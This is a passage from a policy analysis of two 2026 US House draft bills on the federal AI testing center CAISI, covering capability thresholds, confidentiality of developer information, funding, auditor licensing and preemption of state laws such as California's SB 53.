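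The House Science Committee's draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* of 16 June 2026 would establish the center in law within NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI that it used at the time. Within 180 days, the center would have to publish a definition of a "covered frontier system" based on capabilities, and update the definition as its director saw fit. It would support this work with research on measuring AI capabilities, in consultation with developers.

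This would be the first public federal capability threshold. Its name would be similar to "covered frontier model" in Trump's executive order, whose threshold is secret, so a model might be covered under one definition and not the other. The definition would have few direct legal consequences, because testing would remain voluntary and the draft gives the director no power to regulate.

A definition that the center published on instructions from Congress could have more effect in California. The Department of Technology has to consider thresholds in federal guidance and match definitions in federal law or regulation where that suits SB 53's purposes. The center's definition would clearly deserve consideration, but it is less certain that the department would have to match it, because the document would be neither a statute nor an ordinary regulation. A capability definition would also fit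 badly with SB 53's preference for thresholds that developers can check before training. Still, of the current proposals, this one offers the most direct route from the center's tests to a state threshold.

Another part of the draft could partly block that route. Any information that a developer gives the center would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the center could not publish it without the developer's consent. No federal, state or local government could use it "to regulate an activity" of that developer related to the information. The argument for this protection is that developers won't share unreleased models with the center if it passes information to regulators, and the dispute over Fable 5 gave them reason to be cautious. But the protection might make the best evidence about American models unusable under the laws meant to cover them.

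How much evidence the clause would exclude depends on its interpretation. A developer's own test results and compute figures are clearly information it provided. The center's scores on a model the developer gave it access to are harder to classify, because the center produced them. If a court treated them as the developer's information, the California Attorney General could not use a score to penalize that company. Using scores from many companies to change a general threshold seems further from the clause's purpose, but a company covered by the new threshold might well sue. Congress could settle this by adding that the clause doesn't apply to results the center has published.

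The draft also leaves publication to the director, who "may" release evaluations. Requiring publication of results for American models within, say, 90 days of release would have been much more useful to the states. Giving the director the choice is still a small improvement, since White House officials, not the center's leadership, ordered the halt in June. The director would also have to be included in interagency White House discussions on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. With those rights, the center might have had more say in the early decisions about Fable 5.

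The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center, twice what Congress provides now, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Some lawmakers tried to get closer to $100 million. According to Transformer, they could not formally offer their amendments because a House rule prevents bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for the center. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House Science Committee had put off the question of funding, and that its chairman, Brian Babin, said it was important that the center have enough money.

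Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that with $20 million the center could do roughly what it does now, a little better and on a slightly larger scale. He is probably right about testing, but the center would also have a new duty to define a frontier system, and the same money would have to cover tests of American and foreign models, security research and comparisons with China.

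The draft would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move the center to another part of the department or make it a separate agency. The center would stay in NIST in the meantime. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State Department because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with finding fault with American products. The Energy Department also has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing.

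Such a move could make the center's test results harder to use under the state laws. A center inside a security department would probably get classified information and computing power more easily, but more of its results would likely stay secret.

### The draft Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader proposal on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That amount is ten times the center's regular funding and somewhat more than its British counterpart receives.

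Large frontier developers would have to prepare plans for handling risks before releasing new models. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, they would also publish a report on each new model and tell the center about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. These duties resemble those in SB 53, but the reports would go to a federal body that also tests models.

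The draft would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and give it what the Institute for Law & AI calls a "quasi-regulatory role". Its main new power would be to license independent verification organizations, which are private companies or nonprofits that audit developers. According to Transformer, developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

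The power to license auditors might help more in setting thresholds than the extra money. If the center could require auditors, as a condition of their licenses, to record each model's training compute and run a common set of held-out tests, it would soon have most of the data for a table like the one above. But the published summaries of the draft don't mention such a condition, and the data would leave out small developers' models if only large developers were audited.

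Under this bill, the center would have less influence on the definitions than under the AI Security and Innovation Act. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" among the terms the bill itself would define. So Congress would apparently set the thresholds, as the state legislatures did, and a later Congress would have to revise them. The center's tests could inform that revision, but a number in a federal statute might be even harder to change than one in a state law.

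The draft's most contentious provision would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. SB 53 already does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, so California's annual review could lose much of its purpose during that time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the override as a central feature of a proposal that otherwise addresses many of the same subjects as the state laws, from transparency to whistleblower protection.

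Supporters of a single national threshold have a reasonable case. Developers now have to watch three legislatures, any of which could change its threshold, and a federal body with access to unreleased models is better placed than a state agency to judge where to set one. But for three years the override would also prevent states from trying different thresholds, and such trials could show whether a lower threshold catches more dangerous models or only creates paperwork.

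McGuireWoods (2026) reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI considered the draft inadequate. In July, Transformer described the override as too broad for most Democrats and wrote that the draft had "all but killed" its own chances in this Congress. Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced the draft by then and were trying to pass parts of it separately. Transformer suggested that lawmakers might take up the licensing plan after the November elections, but no later action on it is known.
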